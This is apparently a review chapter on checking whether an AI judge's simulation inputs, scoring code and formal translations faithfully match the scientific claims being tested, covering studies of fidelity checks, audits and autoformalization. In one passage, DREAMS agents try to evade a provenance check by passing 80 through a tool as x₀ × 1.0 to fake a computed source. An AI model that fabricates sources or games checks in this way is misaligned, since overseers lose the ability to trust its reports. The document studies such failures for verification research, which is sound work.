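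Agents don't reliably notice when every available specification is missing a feature of the real system. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents had to work out how well a plate conducts heat by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In some tasks the simulator lacked a feature of the real plate, such as a glued joint that slows the heat. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the right answer. In one example, the best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12 percent too low.

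The agents had to give ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the true values. When physics was missing, the ranges from seven of the nine models contained the true values in only 20 to 62 percent of cases. The exceptions were GPT-6 Astra, at 94 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 99 percent. In tasks that offered a choice of simulators, the current models generally picked the right one if it was there, but most did badly when none of the options was right. Only three tasks tested this last case. Asking the agents for wider ranges didn't help.

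Astra and Fable did well largely because of how they designed their experiments. For example, they heated the plate gently, so the missing physics had little effect. A judge could similarly test a claim under conditions where its simulator is most trustworthy, provided that the claim covers those conditions. But Astra and Fable could compare the simulator with fresh measurements of the plate, whereas a judge that only runs simulations would have to learn about the joint from another source.

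### What many runs cost

Running twenty versions of the cooling pin takes almost no computing time, but most simulations take longer. Ten open choices with only two settings each give 1,024 specifications. Running them all for Paimon's lithium calculation would take more than 12,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

The shortcut that needs the fewest runs, 11, is to start from one specification and change a single choice at a time. It can miss choices that change the verdict only in combination. For example, the pin with *h* at 5, conductivity at 205 and an insulated tip has a ratio of 1.91. Lowering the conductivity to 165 gives 1.89, and raising *h* to 10 gives 1.83. Neither change alone flips the verdict at a pass mark of 1.8, but making both gives 1.798, which does flip it.

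A random sample of specifications can catch such combinations. If a tenth of the specifications would refute the claim, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Thirty runs of the lithium calculation would take 360 hours, so the judge should first use rough calculations to eliminate choices that can't change the verdict, such as the wall temperature in the pin test.

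How much testing is worthwhile also depends on how people will use the verdict. Ye and colleagues argue that a simulation used to suggest ideas needs only a modest check, while one that will guide policy needs the most thorough. They want researchers to report which choices they varied, which results changed and which didn't, and which assumptions they left untested. Untested assumptions are the easiest to leave out, but readers need them to judge how far to trust the reported results.

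### Searching for specifications that make the claim fail

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find out whether a verdict is fragile. Fa and Culjak propose that agents look for failures deliberately. Under their "falsification-first" standard, a claim produced with an agent's help isn't complete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis, or another one, would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the result. Journals would require a runnable version of each analysis, and reviewers would use agents to attack it.

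Their argument is mainly economic. Scientists have always known that they should try to refute their own results, but doing so took time they could spend on the next paper. If an agent can produce a supporting analysis for almost nothing, it can try seriously to refute the result just as cheaply, so there is less excuse for not trying. The argument is weaker for simulations, where computing time may cost far more than the agent's work, but a targeted search should still need fewer runs than a full multiverse analysis.

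Fa and Culjak were writing about the analysis of existing data, but a judge could apply the idea to its specifications. After the judge supported the pin claim, a second agent would look for a change that reversed the verdict. Raising *h* from 10 to 15 is enough, but the second agent would have to explain why 15 is reasonable for a pin in still air. It could also set *h* to 1,000, but that would put the pin in water. The judge should reject that change because the claim isn't about water, and if such changes were allowed, the second agent could refute almost anything.

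A successful attack, like any contrary run, proves different things for different types of claim. For a rule of thumb like this one, the useful result is how ordinary the failing pins are.

The search should also look for modelling choices that would overturn a refutation. A judge that used TIP4P/2005 would refute the true claim about water, and an agent that only attacked claims would have no reason to object. An agent told to attack the verdict would try TIP4P/Ice and find that the claim passes. The judge would then have to decide which force field to trust, and comparing their melting points with the known melting point of ice would settle it.

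Some evidence suggests that agents can do this kind of work. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent system from 2025 that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and limits how often it accepts a false one. In a comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians and in much less time. But POPPER works on existing databases, and Fa and Culjak's experiment has only two agents and one dataset. Neither shows that attacking specifications would make an AI judge's verdicts on simulated claims more accurate.

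Fa and Culjak also warn that more analysis can't replace a new experiment, since an agent that only reworks old data may just collect more explanations that fit it. The same is true of simulations. An attacking agent can show that the verdict on the pin depends on whether *h* is above or below 12, but somebody has to measure a real pin in still air to find out which it is.

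## Which checks compare the input with the claim, and what do they catch?

After a judge has identified that its verdict depends on *h*, it still has to check that its input file describes the pin in the claim. Most automatic checks can't do this. A physics check tests whether a result obeys laws or bounds that hold for any question, such as conservation of energy, so it can be run without the claim. All three versions of the cooling pin conserved energy, including the one in water. A fidelity check compares the input or output with what somebody asked for, so somebody has to write down the request first.

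### Five layers of checks on carbon storage

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check when simulating carbon dioxide stored deep underground. A language model reads the request and writes parts of the input file for the simulator GEOS. Ordinary code, which always gives the same output for the same input, writes other parts and runs the checks.

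| Check | When | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Before the run | Is the file in a form that GEOS accepts? | All the required elements are present |
| Admissibility | Before the run | Are the values physically possible and compatible? | The density of the rock is positive |
| Input fidelity | Before the run | Does the set-up match the request? | The injection rate and stopping time are right |
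| Physics | After the run | Does the result obey physical laws? | The stored gas increases by the amount injected |
| Output fidelity | After the run | Do the results match the request? | The right amount of gas is in the rock when injection stops |

The system accepts a run only if it finishes and passes every check that applies. A warning or a missing result also blocks acceptance.

The team learned during development that the physics checks weren't enough. A request called for injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring the store without injection until day 3,650. The generated files set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop injection on time. The runs still passed the mass-balance check, which only compares the increase in stored gas with the amount the simulation injected. The requested schedule adds up to about 252 million kilograms,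 while injecting 5 kilograms per second for all 3,650 days would add up to nearly 1.6 billion, more than six times as much. If the claim were that the requested schedule keeps the pressure in the rock within a safe limit, a judge using these runs could have refuted it even if it was true.

Code now builds the injection schedule from the request. One check compares the injection rate and period in the file with those requested. Another requires the stored mass to be within 1 percent of 252 million kilograms when injection stops, and to change very little afterwards. Five new runs of the same request passed, with errors of less than one part in a million. These runs show that the fix works for this request, but not how the system would handle a schedule its developers hadn't thought of.

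An input error can also leave the output looking right. Taverniers and colleagues introduced seven defects, one at a time, into a valid input file and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Five of the defects stopped the program or failed the physics checks. The sixth gave the rock a negative density, which the physics checks missed because they test only the fluid's density. The admissibility check normally catches this error.

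The seventh defect gave the seal the same permeability as the reservoir below it, so it no longer worked as a seal. The value is ordinary for rock, and the output matched that of the correct model over the simulated period. A judge testing whether the store would hold its gas for a thousand years could have started from this leaky model, and a short trial run would not have revealed the error. To catch this error, a check has to compare each layer's permeability with the value requested for that layer.

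Some fidelity checks are too loose to show that the input matches the claim. One of the system's permeability checks passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. It catches most unit errors but doesn't test whether the value belongs to the right layer.

### Valid files that fail every time

The study's main experiment shows that a valid input file can be far from acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for two problems. One began with a plume of gas already in the rock, and the other had an injection well and a production well. The model made ten attempts at each problem with each of four set-ups, 80 attempts in total. Each set-up in the table adds to the one before it.

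| Set-up | Files with a valid structure | Accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding documentation, example files and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding code that repairs the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Adding code that builds the initial state and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the third set-up, all ten plume files had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten well files broke the requested relationship between the pressure in the wells and the pressure in the rock, and the tenth failed a pressure limit before the run. The request defined the initial pressure as that of a column of brine with one atmosphere of pressure at a stated height, so the language model needed to calculate the brine's density down the whole column with the chosen fluid model. It wrote plausible numbers instead of doing this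 calculation, which code can do exactly.

The perfect score partly reflects the choice of problems, because the team developed its code while working on these two and both have an initial state that follows from a formula. The next claim a judge tests may be about a battery, and nobody has written such code for batteries.

Repairs can also make a file less faithful. During development, the language model once rewrote a whole file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver. GEOS then exited without taking any time steps. When the system repairs a user-supplied file, it now allows only one local edit at a time and reruns the checks after each one.

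The system's assumption log lists the defaults that its code supplies, with a reason for each. It omits the values that the language model wrote, because the finished file doesn't distinguish numbers the user requested from numbers the model inferred. JutulGPT's log, by contrast, left out a simulator default. Taverniers and colleagues propose tracing every value to its origin (the request, the model, an example file, a rule or a default), but they haven't built this yet.

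They tried asking a language model to look for contradictions between the request and the file. They tested it on 12 pairs of files, each with one correct file and one that contradicted the request in a way the other checks didn't cover. The model found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a human. Only 12 of its 23 objections were therefore right. The team had decided beforehand that the model must approve at least 11 of the correct files, so they left it out of the main evaluation.

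### Rebuilding the equations from the file

For some simulators, a program can work out which equations an input file encodes and compare them with the intended ones. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, do this for MOOSE, a simulator for heat, flow, stress and other physics. A MOOSE file lists objects that each add one known term to an equation or one boundary condition. Their program reads the list, rebuilds the equations, and checks each term, boundary condition, initial condition and stated coefficient against a reference. The fidelity score is

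score = 1 − (weight of the failed checks / weight of all the checks),

where errors in the structure of an equation carry more weight than errors in a parameter.

Suppose the reference for the cooling pin has four items, with invented weights: conduction along the rod (3), heat loss through the side (3), the wall temperature (2) and the insulated tip (2). A file that fixes the tip at air temperature fails only the last item and scores 0.8. Song and colleagues count a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85, so this one would not count.

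Three language models were tested on 220 described problems. When the models had only the simulator's error messages to fix their files with, 39 to 40 percent of the problems ended with a file that ran but scored below 0.85, which was about half of all the files that ran. When the models instead received a list of mismatches in the equations, this share fell to 28 to 31 percent of the problems, or about a third of the files that ran. A file counted as running even if it only started solving before its first error.

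Many wrong files survived, probably in part because, while a model was working, the program compared its file with a reference that the model itself had extracted from the description. Experts wrote the reference for the final score, but the models never saw it, and in practice there would be no expert reference. A model that misreads "cooling pin" as a pin in water will put water in both the reference and the file, so the two will agree.

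The score also leaves out coefficients that a file calculates through a chain of material definitions. A seal with the wrong permeability could therefore pass if its file sets the value this way.

### What Yang's Judge Agent catches

Yang reports a much larger reduction in errors. The Judge Agent applies five tests to a spec.md file before any code runs. It checks that the units are consistent, that the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible, that the problem matches its stated type, and that the calculation is feasible with the available computing resources. It also checks that the problem is well posed, which means that a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly. After the run, it audits the result for conservation, symmetry and physical bounds.

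Without the Judge Agent, the system gave silently wrong answers in 56 of 134 cases (42 percent). The tests before the run reduced this to eight cases, and the audit afterwards reduced it to two (1.5 percent). The 134 cases were 12 problems that Yang used to develop the tests, 72 from outside scientists, and 50 that Yang designed to be difficult.

The 72 outside tasks are the strongest evidence. Twelve scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved and judged the system's answers against their own, so a correct answer to a misread problem would normally count as a failure. The system succeeded on 38 tasks (53 percent) without the Judge Agent and on 64 (89 percent) with it. Of the eight failures with it, the Judge Agent rejected three tasks as ill posed and two as ambiguously worded, two ran out of memory, and only one produced a wrong answer. A judge of claims would call the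 five rejected tasks "not testable".

Most of this benefit seems to come from checking the mathematics. Removing the test for well-posedness reduced successes from 64 to 50, more than removing any other test. But the pin in water would pass all five tests, because its units agree, its conditions are compatible, and it has exactly one solution, which takes little computation to find. Both this pin and the one with its tip at air temperature would also pass the audit.

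A misspecification can still show up in a physics check if it makes the result physically impossible. In one example, the system was reconstructing a medical scan without the Judge Agent and assumed that the scanner had turned through 360 degrees, when it had turned through only 180. The image had doubled edges and thousands of negative values where none should exist.

Yang tested misspecification with 20 vague or incomplete requests, such as "Solve the wave equation" with no region or starting state. The agent that writes the specifications got the equations wrong in four of them. Yang writes in one passage that the Judge Agent caught all four errors, but elsewhere gives a catch rate of 75 percent. The lower figure may count only the three errors that the system corrected by itself, since the fourth needed a human. Four cases are too few to estimate the catch rate well, because even catching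 all four is statistically consistent with a true rate of about 40 percent. The Judge Agent caught these errors through inconsistent units or unphysical parameters, which a plausible misreading of a claim wouldn't produce.

The reported count of two remaining failures may be slightly too low, because the paper's list of the 50 difficult cases includes three that the audit missed. Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest that Yang acknowledges in the paper. An independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them. Three outside researchers reproduced the results on the 12 development problems, but Yang had built the tests on those same problems.

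### Asking where each number came from

A judge can also check its specification one value at a time. *DREAMS*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes a team of AI agents that runs DFT calculations with this kind of check. To use a supervised tool, an agent must state the purpose of the calculation and give a reason for every parameter. For parameters that experts have marked as sensitive, it must also name the earlier result that supplied the value. A program checks that the earlier result exists and contains that value. A language model then judges each parameter against its stated reason and, for some tools, whether the parameters make sense together. When the agents report a final number, another judge traces it back through every calculation that contributed to it.

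In one study, the agents calculated where a carbon monoxide molecule binds most strongly on a platinum surface. The simulated cell needs a layer of vacuum to separate the surface from its repeated copies. The agents had used a 12-ångström layer throughout without testing whether it was thick enough. When they set up the final calculations, the first judge accepted the value because they had used it consistently. The judge that reviewed the final report could see the whole chain of calculations and rejected the value. The agents then tried thicknesses from 10 to 18 ångströms, which changed the result by no more than 0.002 electronvolts, so 12 ångströms had been thick enough.

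The agents also tried to get around the rules. One agent needed a source for an energy cutoff of 80 rydbergs, a precision setting that the tests hadn't justified. It entered 80 into a calculation tool with the expression x₀, and then with x₀ × 1.0, so that the tool would return 80 as a computed result. The judge rejected both attempts. An agent that must name a source for every value may therefore make one up, so a record of sources is only useful if something checks them.

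Without this supervision, the same agents completed only 81 percent of the essential steps successfully, but their answer was within 0.2 percent of a human expert's because errors in different parts of the calculation partly cancelled out. Comparing only the final answers would have made the work look nearly perfect. With supervision, every essential step succeeded, but token use rose from 1.8 million to about 24 million.

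Wang and colleagues tested the judge on 145 realistic tool calls, some valid and some with one planted defect. It flagged two valid calls and missed five defects. It did far better than the language model that flagged almost every GEOS file, perhaps because the judge has a narrower task and is given the reason for each parameter. The team had also refined the judge's rules on similar scenarios, so it may make more mistakes on unfamiliar work.

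A calculation can pass every parameter check and still be wrong because its physical model is unsuitable. In experiments, the carbon monoxide molecule sits directly above a platinum atom, but the fully checked calculation puts it in a hollow between three atoms, a well-known failure of common functionals. The agents repeated the comparison with 2,000 variations of a functional, and the hollow was still more favourable by more than ten standard deviations. A judge with this evidence would confidently reject a true claim about where the molecule sits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't establish that a result is physically correct.

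### Comparing the instruction with the scoring code

The judge's observable and pass mark also need checking, because a correct simulation can still lead to a wrong verdict if the scoring is wrong. Robotics researchers have the same problem when they give a simulated robot an instruction, such as "shake the bottle", and use a short piece of code to decide whether it succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimAudit, which looks for cases where the code does not match the instruction.

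SimAudit first has a language model write down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and what the scoring code accepts, using only the code. This keeps the code from influencing how the model reads the instruction. The model then suggests up to four situations in which the two would conflict. SimAudit creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original scoring code on it. Finally, a separate model looks at pictures of the scene, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot did what the instruction asked.

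In one task, the robot had to place a mouse on a stand. The code checked only that the mouse was within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and that the grippers had received a command to open. SimAudit had the robot hold the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand and send the command. The code recorded a success while the mouse was still in the gripper.

Across 142 tasks, SimAudit proposed 568 situations, and the code gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After reviewing the pictures and removing duplicates, the researchers were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. The code accepted a failure in 40 of these and rejected a success in 21. Two human annotators agreed with every one. On average, an audit cost 78 cents and took 18 minutes per task.

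The defects have five causes, all of which could also occur when a judge tests a claim. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Cause | Defects | Robot example | Equivalent in a claim test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | Lifting the bottle counts as shaking it | A battery passes after reaching 10 volts once, without cycling |
| Indirect signal | 16 | The code reads the command to the gripper, not the position of its fingers | The judge reads an orbital energy as if it were an oxidation potential |
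| Unstated requirement | 15 | A stapler fails because it is turned by 5 degrees | A cooling pin fails because it is too heavy |
| Loose geometry or threshold | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | An alloy passes at 200 percent elongation when the claim is 300 |
| Verdict too early | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | A steel beam passes before it has had time to creep |

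The researchers then corrected the scoring code and rescored the same runs by existing robot-control models. The corrections changed up to 9.1 percent of a model's verdicts, but the rankings stayed the same. On one set of tasks, every model's success rate rose because most of the defects there had caused unfair rejections. A judge should therefore check for scoring errors that understate success as well as those that overstate it.

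A judge could use the same method on its own tests, as a form of back-translation. One model would describe what the claim requires, and another, using only the input file and the scoring code, would describe what would count as a pass. The judge would then run a case on which the two descriptions disagree. For the battery claim, an ordinary electrolyte surviving 10 volts would reveal the flaw in the simulation with unbreakable bonds. The final review would be harder than it is for robots, because anyone can see from a picture that a mouse isn't on its stand, but a picture of a crystal doesn't show whether "barrier" means what the claim's author meant.

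### A practical audit record

A judge can combine these methods by keeping a record with one row for each choice in its specification. The record for the cooling pin in still air might look like this.

| Phrase in the claim | Input | Source of the value | Who chose it | Fixed before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aluminium" | *k* = 200 | Between two textbook values, 165 and 205 | Judge | Yes |
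| "cooling pin" | *h* = 10 | The previous paragraph describes a sealed box with no fan; the number is an estimate | Author for still air, judge for the number | Yes |
| "Doubling the length" | 50 mm and 100 mm | The claim gives the factor of two but no starting length | Author for the factor, judge for 50 mm | Yes |
| "the heat it sheds" | Heat entering at the wall | The usual measure for a cooling pin | Judge | Yes |
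| "nearly doubles" | A ratio of at least 1.8 | None | Judge | Yes |
| None | No heat through the tip | A textbook approximation | Judge | Yes |
| None | The same *k* at every temperature | Simulator default | Nobody | No, found afterwards |

The first two columns can show where the claim and the inputs don't match. If a phrase in the claim has no matching input, the test may be missing a condition. An input with no matching phrase is an assumption, and the judge should ask whether changing it would change the verdict. Splitting the inputs by region would also expose the leaky seal, because the seal and the reservoir would have separate rows with the same permeability.

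A program should fill in the input column from the settings that the simulator used, so that defaults appear too. Each source should be specific enough to check, such as a sentence in the claim or a page in a textbook, and a separate model or person should check it. This matters because a value described as "computed" may only be a number multiplied by one, as happened with the DREAMS agents.

The last column matters most for choices that the claim leaves vague. The pin's ratio was 1.83, so a judge that set the pass mark after the run could reach either verdict. The AutoMat agent that guessed which column held the temperature could also have changed its choice after seeing the result. If it had had to record the column and the range before calculating anything, any later change would have been visible.

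For this to work, the judge has to save a dated copy of the record before the first run, preferably with somebody else, since the judge could backdate its own file. For the 72 outside tasks, Yang similarly set the success criteria and shared them with the coordinator about three weeks before the first run. But the criteria weren't in a public registry, and Yang registered the study only afterwards.

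The judge can still correct mistakes when the specification is fixed in advance. If the record has *h* at 10 and the input file has 1,000, the judge should correct the file and rerun the simulation. But if the judge changes the record from 10 to 15 after seeing the ratio, it has created a new specification and should report the results of both specifications.

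## What can be learned from checking translations of mathematics into formal language?

Mathematicians face the same problem of checking an input against a claim when they use a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used checker, can confirm that a statement is well formed (that it compiles) and that a proof of it is correct, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Researchers call machine translation into such a language autoformalization, and a translation faithful if it keeps the original meaning. Some of their methods for checking faithfulness could help a judge, although the case for using them on simulations rests mostly on analogy.

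*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One compact set is the interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints. The theorem means that there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y", the statement becomes that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y. Lean accepts proofs of both versions, so a successful proof doesn't show that the translation was right.

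A third version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. But it is the most literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't mention the condition either. Mathematicians take the condition for granted, as materials scientists do with many DFT settings.

### How often statements compile but change meaning

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two language models both rated it faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced translations that compiled for 87 percent of the statements, but acceptable translations for only 58 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. Most of the improvement in compile rate from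 the agent's tools came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled because of this feedback were not rated faithful by both models.

Simulation agents can go wrong in the same way. Song and colleagues describe how a model repairing a MOOSE file may delete a block that refers to something undefined. If that block represents change over time, the repaired file runs but solves for a steady state instead.

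Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote without tools, compared with 21 percent of its own. AI reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, found real errors in only four of the 54 translations it rejected. Lean provided further evidence of grading mistakes: in nine cases, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent. On short textbook statements, the checker now seems to make more mistakes than the translator.

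### Translating back and comparing

One check is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. The translator shouldn't see the original, since it might copy it. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a blind translator, then has a judge decide whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. If both are true, the formal statement is faithful. If only the first is true, the formal statement is stronger than the original, which also passes in this study. A judge of scientific claims couldn't accept a stronger claim, because it can be false even when the original is true.

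*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a second translation into logic so that a program can make the comparison. A language model translated 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law into logic, then into English, then into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. They were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the set of rules, and the best repair methods raised this to 85 to 95 percent.

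The two formal translations can be equivalent without being faithful to the original. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version made from it and the second translation will lack it too. A separate model that compared the English texts flagged about 16 percent of the rules that passed the equivalence check as having drifted in meaning, though this model is unreliable on legal language. Rules that failed the check were flagged 1.4 to 2.5 times as often. The rules that were hard to repair included numerical limits that depend on another quantity. Claims about materials often contain such limits, for example a maximum temperature that depends on the load.

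### Probing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh instead test what follows from the formal statement. Their system makes wrong versions of the original sentence by mechanical rules, such as swapping the order of two phrases or dropping a condition. A language model then writes probes, statements that should follow from the original but not from a wrong version, or the reverse. For the theorem about maximums, one probe could be that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound. Lean tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each probe from the candidate translation, and the system compares the successes and failures with the expected pattern.

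The table shows how many unfaithful translations each method caught, with false alarms on no more than about 3 percent of faithful ones.

| Method | Unfaithful translations caught |
|---|---|
| Check that the statement compiles | 11% |
| Try to prove the statement | 41% |
| Translate it back and compare | 59% |
| Ask a language model | 63% |
| Use probe statements | 90% |

This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers made the wrong translations by applying mechanical rules that introduce the same kinds of error the probes target. But the probes also did well on 384 translations written by a language model. They agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.77, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and a language model acting as the judge agreed with the experts at 0.58.

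The method also has a logical weakness. In Lean, a provable statement follows from any other statement, so a perfect prover could derive the probe about upper bounds from the trivial version of the theorem too. The probe can separate the two versions only if the prover is too limited to prove the probe without using the candidate. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their equivalence check by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from.

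### Aligning phrases with code

A verdict on a whole statement doesn't show where the error is. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark in which a model links phrases in the original to the matching pieces of Lean code and labels each link faithful or unfaithful. The model can also link phrases from the surrounding textbook. A phrase or piece of code with no match gets a one-sided link, which the model also labels because some omissions and additions are harmless. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 4,982 links in 460 items, and 296 of the items contain at least one error.

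One mistranslation comes from a linear algebra textbook that uses the symbol F for either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version covers only the complex numbers. To find the error, a reader has to check the code against a definition earlier in the book. An older benchmark had published this translation as correct.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding errors, with an F1 score of 47.8 percent. Its verdicts on whole items were about 93 percent accurate, but it found every error in only 34 percent of the faulty items, and in 4.5 percent of those with two or more errors. When it missed an error, it had usually failed to link the relevant phrase and code, rather than linked them and chosen the wrong label. Strict scoring explains a little of this, since Astra found every error in 39 percent of the faulty items when one broad link could count for several narrow ones. A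 judge that relied on such a check could fix one mistake in its specification and leave another.

Feng and colleagues also made 146 items that lacked the surrounding context, and 85 of them could not be decided without it. Astra recognised only 28 percent of those 85 as undecidable. One was a theorem about isosceles triangles whose Lean version includes equilateral ones, so whether the translation is faithful depends on the author's definition of "isosceles". Astra called it faithful in all three attempts. When the researchers supplied either definition, Astra gave the right answer every time. A judge that made the same mistake with a scientific claim would give a verdict when it should return "not testable".

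### Using test cases to choose between readings

When two readings of a sentence both seem reasonable, its author can choose between them by considering a case where they differ. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies this method to 541 assertions about Java programs. One is that an item inserted at a valid position in a list will then be at that position.

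Their system, Monty, uses a language model to write five formal versions of each assertion. Monty tests each version on the program, translates the version back into English and scores how well the clauses match. It keeps the best-scoring version that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that the program violates. If both score well enough, Monty finds an input for which the two versions give different results and prompts the user to say what should happen. For the list, this input is an empty value.

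With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, Monty raised the share of answers that were correct from 75 to 92 percent on the main dataset, partly by withholding answers that scored poorly. With Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 91 to 93 percent on a smaller set. Monty's questions to a simulated user, which knew the right answer, contributed little. With GPT-oss, an open-weight model, only 15 of the 541 tasks led to a question with a correct version among the two choices, and the simulated user led Monty to the correct version in 13 of them. Comparing clauses was also weak evidence by itself, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

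GPT-oss's first translation was right for 85 percent of the main dataset, but for only 55 percent of 66 deliberately false assertions about the program. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models are biased towards assertions that look valid. An AI judge with this bias could correct a false claim while translating it, and then report that the simulation supports the original claim.

### Applying alignment and probes to the cooling pin

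Phrase alignment applies most directly to simulation. The audit record for the cooling pin already pairs phrases with inputs, and a judge could label each pair, as in FaithAlign. Suppose a specification for the pin in still air contains two mistakes: it sets *h* to 1,000 and fixes the tip at air temperature. The labels might look like this.

| Phrase | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Doubling the length" | 50 mm and 100 mm | Faithful |
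| A sealed box with no fan (previous paragraph) | *h* = 1,000 | Unfaithful |
| "nearly doubles" | A ratio of at least 1.8 | Undecidable |
| None | Wall at 80 °C | Harmless, because it cancels out |
| None | Tip at air temperature | Harmful |

The only phrase that contradicts the value of *h* is in the previous paragraph, and Astra failed to link 69 percent of the errors that involved context. No phrase contradicts the tip condition, so the judge needs to know some physics to recognise the mistake.

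Probes need more adaptation, because a simulator can't derive one statement from another. A judge can instead change an input and check whether the output responds as it should. If a claim concerns the effect of X, setting X to zero should remove the effect. Software engineers call the general technique metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as checking relations among several runs instead of comparing each output with a known answer.

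The pin loses heat only to the air, so setting *h* to zero should stop the heat loss. It does when the tip is insulated, but when the tip is fixed at air temperature, the 50 mm pin still loses *kA*θ₀/*L*, or 4.7 watts, where *A* is its cross-sectional area. This test therefore exposes a mistake that the energy check missed. Shrinking the pin to zero length also exposes it, because the calculated heat loss grows without limit when it should fall to zero.

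Setting the extra length to zero is a much weaker probe, because both runs then simulate the same pin and the ratio is 1 in every specification. The specification with the pin in water passes all these probes, since setting *h* to zero also overwrites the wrong value. Phrase alignment can catch that mistake, so a judge should use both methods.

The closest test of limiting-case probes is on planning models, which find, for example, the cheapest way to meet demand. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, check that the cost is zero when there is no demand and that extra capacity never makes the best plan worse. Their tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56 percent of the core errors. They also caught 40 percent of the errors that left the final answer unchanged and so couldn't be found by comparing answers. But Li and Hai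 prove that changing one quantity at a time can't reveal a coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor. The pin in water has this kind of error, because its *h* is 100 times too large.

*Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) applies metamorphic testing directly to simulations. It also describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine software systems. That study concluded that people still needed to validate the relations. A judge would need similar care, because a wrong relation could lead it to reject a correct specification.

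Back-translation has had a partial test in simulation. Song and colleagues' program rebuilds equations without a language model, and so acts as a back-translator. Of 766 faulty files, 12.5 percent had errors only in their coefficients or materials. These files scored 0.94 on average, high enough to count as faithful despite their errors.

### Where simulation differs from mathematics

None of these studies tests whether the methods make a judge's verdicts on scientific claims more accurate, and some of their strengths depend on mathematics. Lean can prove that two statements are equivalent in every case, but a simulator computes one case at a time, so two specifications can agree on every case tested and still differ on others. Li and Hai can rule out false alarms in principle because a mathematical theory establishes how a correct planning model must respond, but a judge often has no such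 theory for its simulation.

Setting a quantity to zero can also change the problem in unexpected ways. Suppose the claim is that most of the drag on a ball comes from air pressure and only a little from friction at its surface. A judge that sets the air's viscosity to zero might expect most of the drag to remain. But in an ideal flow without viscosity, the air closes smoothly behind the ball and there is no drag. The judge could wrongly conclude that a correct specification was faulty.

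A simulation also contains many more choices with no counterpart in the original claim than a formal statement does. About 16 percent of FaithAlign's links are one-sided, but for a DFT input file most links could be, because a claim rarely mentions the functional or the cell size. A back-translation of the file would include many details missing from the claim, and Liu and colleagues found language models too sensitive even to differences in phrasing. Linking and back-translation would both miss defaults that the file doesn't state.

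Finally, a faithful formal statement has the same meaning as the original, so a proof of one is also a proof of the other. A simulation's physical model only approximates the world, so even a faithful translation can lead to a wrong result. For example, a judge that used the TIP4P/2005 water model to test a claim about freezing could match every phrase to a suitable input, pass every limiting-case probe, and still reject a true claim.
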